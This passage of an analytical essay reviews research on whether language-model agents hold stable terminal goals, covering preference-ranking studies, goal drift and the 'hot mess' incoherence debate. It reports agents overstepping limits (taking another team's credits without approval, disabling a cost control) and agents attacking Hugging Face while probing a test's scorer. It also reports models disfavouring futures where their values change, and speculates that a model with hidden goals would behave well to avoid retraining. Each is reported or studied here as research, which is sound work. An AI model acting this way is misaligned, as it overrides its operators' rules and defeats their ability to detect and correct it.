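Watching the brother for longer wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest account, as scientists do when several theories fit, may not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. An account in which he wants his sister dead and always picks the worst plan needs hardly any more code than one in which he wants her to live and picks the best, since two minus signs turn one into the other. The account with no goal is among the shortest. This argument depends on a reasonable programming language, and they admit that nobody has settled what counts as one.

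Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to bring her own assumptions about what the agent wants or how well it plans. People make such assumptions constantly, and often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about humans, but the mathematics applies just as well to a language model.

### Taking away the benefit

If we assume only that an agent usually takes sensible steps towards what it wants, we can test whether it wants something as a means by removing whatever the thing is good for and seeing whether the agent still pursues it. The shopper, for example, took her keys out of her pocket when she heard about the chocolate. Langosco's team, whose agent ran past the coin, also trained an agent to open chests with keys on levels where keys were scarce. On levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't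 use.

The result of such a test still depends on how competent we think the agent is. Say that a model which treats bookings as an end would carry on after a cancellation 90 per cent of the time, and that a model which treats them as a means would carry on 5 per cent of the time, through carelessness. We start by thinking the two equally likely. If the model carries on, the probability that it treats bookings as an end becomes

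0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95

But if careless models overlook 60 per cent of cancellations, the probability is only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and we have learned very little. A tester should check whether the model noticed the cancellation, perhaps by asking it if the trip is still on. Stopping isn't conclusive either, because a model that wanted completed bookings might stop if it wanted the user's approval more.

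Researchers can also look inside a model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way across a grid to a goal square, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. In its internal representations they found a rough map of where it was and where the goal was, and its moves were broadly consistent with this map. That makes the "habit" account less plausible for this agent. But the experimenters chose the goal square, and finding its location in the model's representations doesn't show why the model moves toward it.

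### Do models have consistent preferences?

If a model has terminal goals, we might expect it to rank possible outcomes consistently. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 23 language models and a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer. They put each question in both orders, since the order can sway the answer. Then they looked for average utilities, μ, and amounts of variation, σ², that would best predict the choices:

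P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ converts a difference into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and each has a σ² of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. The largest models had them in less than 1 per cent of all sets of three outcomes, whereas answering at random would produce them in a quarter. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

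They also tested whether models value some things as means. They wrote 20 short scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One starting situation might have a 70 per cent chance of ending well and the other a 20 per cent chance. If a model gives the good ending a utility of 1 and the bad one 0, and values the starting situations only for what they lead to, it should give them

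U(first start) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

U(second start) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

This is a small-scale version of Bellman's equation. The utilities of more capable models fit the pattern better, and the fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. So the more capable models rate steps partly by where they lead. But a model trained on a great deal of text about people has learned that a job interview is worth more if it is likely to lead to a job. It could apply that knowledge to the scenarios without having either outcome as a goal.

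Mazeika and colleagues also tested for goal preservation by adding outcomes in which the model's own preference between two things had flipped. Larger models tended to rate these futures lower, especially when the flipped preference was strong. An agent that judged the future by its present goal would do the same. Rating a future low is very different from acting to prevent it, though, and Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that present models resist changes to their values.

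### Choosing work and then having to do it

People often say they prefer one thing and then choose another, and a model that only has to type "A" or "B" faces no consequences for its answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models from ten companies do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, which was either tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

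In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on Wang and colleagues' ratings, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one with a comfortable answer only about one time in seven. The models also preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgements, and scientific and technical work to real estate.

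Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. This seems fair for the dislike of tedious jobs, since developers often reward models for doing them. The label is less convincing for what the researchers call leisure. They first let models write freely, then constructed questions that would produce similar writing, and found that models nearly always preferred those questions. The free writing and the preference may both come from the same writing habit.

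Like Mazeika and colleagues, they found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. They also mention a study by Yamin and others that compared stated and revealed preferences in a similar way and found only moderate consistency.

A dislike of sorting words is a modest goal. The model picks the shorter list when given a choice, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it would take steps to avoid being offered long ones.

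### The same question in a school essay

Mazeika and colleagues also used the utilities they estimated to calculate exchange rates. GPT-4o's rate was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A rate that came from a terminal goal should be much the same whatever the model was writing.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* with five models and more than 1.2 million choices. They asked questions like Mazeika's both in isolation and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but the finer rankings shifted considerably. The exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5, enough to turn a rate of ten to one into four to one or twenty-five to one. Rewording the question or changing the randomness of the model's answers had much less effect.

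In a related experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which had the more interesting culture or was more democratic. The kind of writing significantly changed at least one ranking for about three-quarters of the combinations of country and question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and the small Llama 3.1 8B the least, so greater capability didn't make the rankings more stable here.

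*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It tested models on investment choices and found that the order of their preferences was fairly stable but the intensity was not. Changes in intensity affect a model's choice only when it values two options almost equally. If it values one outcome at 10 and another at 2, a shift of 3 in either value leaves the order the same. If the values are 10 and 9, the same shift can reverse the order. That would explain why the models in Mazeika's experiments looked so consistent across a long list of very different outcomes, and why the exchange rates, which depend on intensity, were so easy to change.

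### Will a model work for what it prefers?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, examined whether models would put more effort into a task if success led to an outcome they preferred. They used Mazeika's method to work out how seven models ranked possible outcomes, and these rankings predicted about 94 per cent of the models' further choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won, such as saving a number of lives in a particular country. Two versions of the prompt were compared, one with an outcome the model had ranked high and one with an outcome it had ranked low.

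Suppose an agent cares about the outcome, and extra effort would raise its chance of winning a prize from 0.3 to 0.4. The effort is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 if the agent values the prize at 100, but only 1 if it values the prize at 10. If effort has any downside for the agent, it should often work harder for the prize it values more.

The models did not write better entries for better prizes. Other models compared the entries in pairs without knowing which prize went with which, and preferred the entry written for the better prize 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve. The judges preferred the entry 76.8 per cent of the time when its writer had been told how important it was to do well, and 61.2 per cent of the time when its writer had been called a "world-class" essayist or translator rather than a "skilled" one.

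When the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, the models wrote worse entries, which the judges preferred to entries with no prize attached only 40.5 per cent of the time. This suggests that the models believed the sponsor was real. But developers quite likely train models to hold back at any mention of a harmful cause, and models could do that without believing in the sponsor. If so, the one effect of the prizes was a trained reaction to the prompt and not a wish about the world.

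This is good evidence that a consistent ranking needn't work as a set of goals. However, the evidence is about writing quality, and a model that writes no better for a prize it prefers might still choose different actions to get it.

### Breaking a rule to finish the job

Models take steps towards goals people give them, and sometimes those steps break the rules. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office jobs on a computer. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running when its budget is about to run out. It can scale the service down and request more money, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In another, it has to save an AI training run before an automatic cost control stops it, and can either export the work or disable the control.

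Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each job in eight versions, varying factors such as whether anyone was watching and how much was at stake. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. Telling the agents that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra cases in that version's 210 runs.

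If the agents had wanted money or computing power for its own sake, they should have taken the credits about as often when the official route was open. They took them more often when it was closed, which suggests that, at least in those additional cases, they used the shortcut as a means to finish the job. But finishing the job wasn't all that mattered to them. Even if all 86 cases came from the blocked version, the agents left the shortcut alone in more than half of its 210 runs. Some may not have found it, but others probably gave weight to the rule.

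An agent can act well outside its task to achieve what it counts as success. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

An agent can pursue a goal without mentioning it in its plans, just as a chess player who writes "take the bishop" is still aiming for checkmate. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) compared models playing the board game Risk under time limits. The final objective appeared in 58.5 per cent of Gemini's plans, 3.1 per cent of Claude's and 0.4 per cent of GPT-5.1's. The low rates don't show that Claude and GPT-5.1 weren't trying to win. Across all the models, turns with plans that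 mentioned the objective gained an average of 5.2 territories, compared with 4.1 for other turns. But the objective also appeared more often in Gemini's plans as it came closer to winning, so the mentions may partly be a result of doing well rather than a cause.

### Keeping hold of a goal

An AI with a terminal goal should be able to keep it through a long task. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) put agents in charge of a fictional hedge fund and told them to maximise its profits. Recent models kept to this goal even under pressure to drop it. But when the researchers gave these models the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted towards something else, the models often carried on in the same direction.

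It is as if a new manager read her predecessor's files, saw that he had stopped trying to make money, and stopped trying too. If she had wanted profits for their own sake, she would have concluded only that he had been doing the job badly. According to the paper, an agent prone to drift may also mistake an instrumental goal for its main one, as the agent with the keys did.

Some agents lose track of their goals without outside interference. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes an experiment called Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's memory was.

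### Wrong goal or hot mess?

When a model fails at a long task, it may have been pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or it may not have been pursuing any goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose a box contains 100 paperclips and we ask three AIs to count them twice each.

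| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 and 120 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

An AI that consistently wanted to exaggerate the number of paperclips would look like the one that says 110 both times.

Hägele and colleagues used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The share of errors that came from variance grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy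 questions. They tended to be more incoherent on the hardest questions, but this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making the models larger reduced the bias faster than the variance, so the models seemed to learn the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers expect that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will more often look like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

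In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that a rock is perfectly coherent by the paper's definition, because it always does the same thing. He also imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error would be tiny and come almost entirely from variance, but he saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't pursue goals contrary to his interests. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, answered that this would be a much better position to be in. He expects measurements of how errors change with scale to predict the behaviour of very advanced AI better than thought experiments do.

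Sohl-Dickstein is right that low bias is good news, but only if the researchers have measured bias against the thing we care about. A burglar who always intends to steal may still choose houses unpredictably. An AI that pursued an unwanted goal by any available means could likewise show high variance in its actions. Most of the questions in these experiments also had a correct answer that the models had every reason to give. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training goals matched the tasks well, and they worry that where the two don't match, bias would come to dominate as models improve.

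*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's experiments don't settle its conclusion, and *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. The measurements are still useful evidence against the specific view that a model that fails must be competently pursuing something else, because failures on these tasks were often just inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several answers reduced the variance without changing the bias. If the AI that answers 100 and 120 averaged four independent answers each time, its variance would fall from 100 to 25 and its incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. An agent can't do this with actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

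### Goals of their own or borrowed ones

The best evidence that models have stable terminal goals comes from the choice experiments. Models rank outcomes fairly consistently, and more capable models do so more consistently. They also show some of the same likes and dislikes when they have to do the work. But how much of one outcome they would trade for another changes between a school essay and a news article, and Zhou and Ackerman couldn't get them to write better for the sake of the outcomes they ranked highest. These preferences are probably real tendencies, but too weak or too dependent on the setting to explain what a model does over a long task.

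Goals taken from the prompt explain more of this behaviour than terminal goals do. An agent tries to save a training run because somebody told it to, writes better when the prompt calls it world-class, and may copy another agent that has strayed from its goal. Claude Sonnet 4's good behaviour also seemed to depend partly on playing the character of Claude. An actor playing Macbeth plans a murder without wanting anyone dead, but the comparison is only partly reassuring, because an agent with access to a company's accounts can do real harm. While the prompt lasts, a goal taken from it can lead an agent to the same means as a goal of its own.

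OpenAI hopes for roughly a model whose single terminal goal is to follow its instructions and which pursues everything else as a means to that, but present agents don't always behave this way. The agents at the hedge fund still had their instructions when they followed the weaker agent's example, and other agents took credits that the rules told them to leave alone. We could still attribute a single terminal goal to the model by saying that it aims to continue its text in whatever way seems most fitting. But this wouldn't help us predict whether the model will take the credits, because it fits everything a model does, just as a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever Shah's robot does next fits everything the robot does.

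Most agents now in use therefore seem best described as having several goals rather than one. An agent may be trying to finish its assigned task while also having some regard for the rules and a dislike of alphabetising. Its instructions and options are a better starting point for predicting what it will do than a guess about what it ultimately wants.

The evidence against hidden goals is much weaker. RobertM complains that the *Hot Mess* paper more or less rules out models with such goals by assumption. A model that had a goal its developers didn't want, and expected them to retrain it if they found out, would have reason to answer exam questions correctly and leave the other team's credits alone. In most of these experiments, it would look just like a model with no such goal. To detect the goal, researchers would have to give the model an opportunity to pursue it that the model believed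 was real, or find the goal in the model's internal workings.
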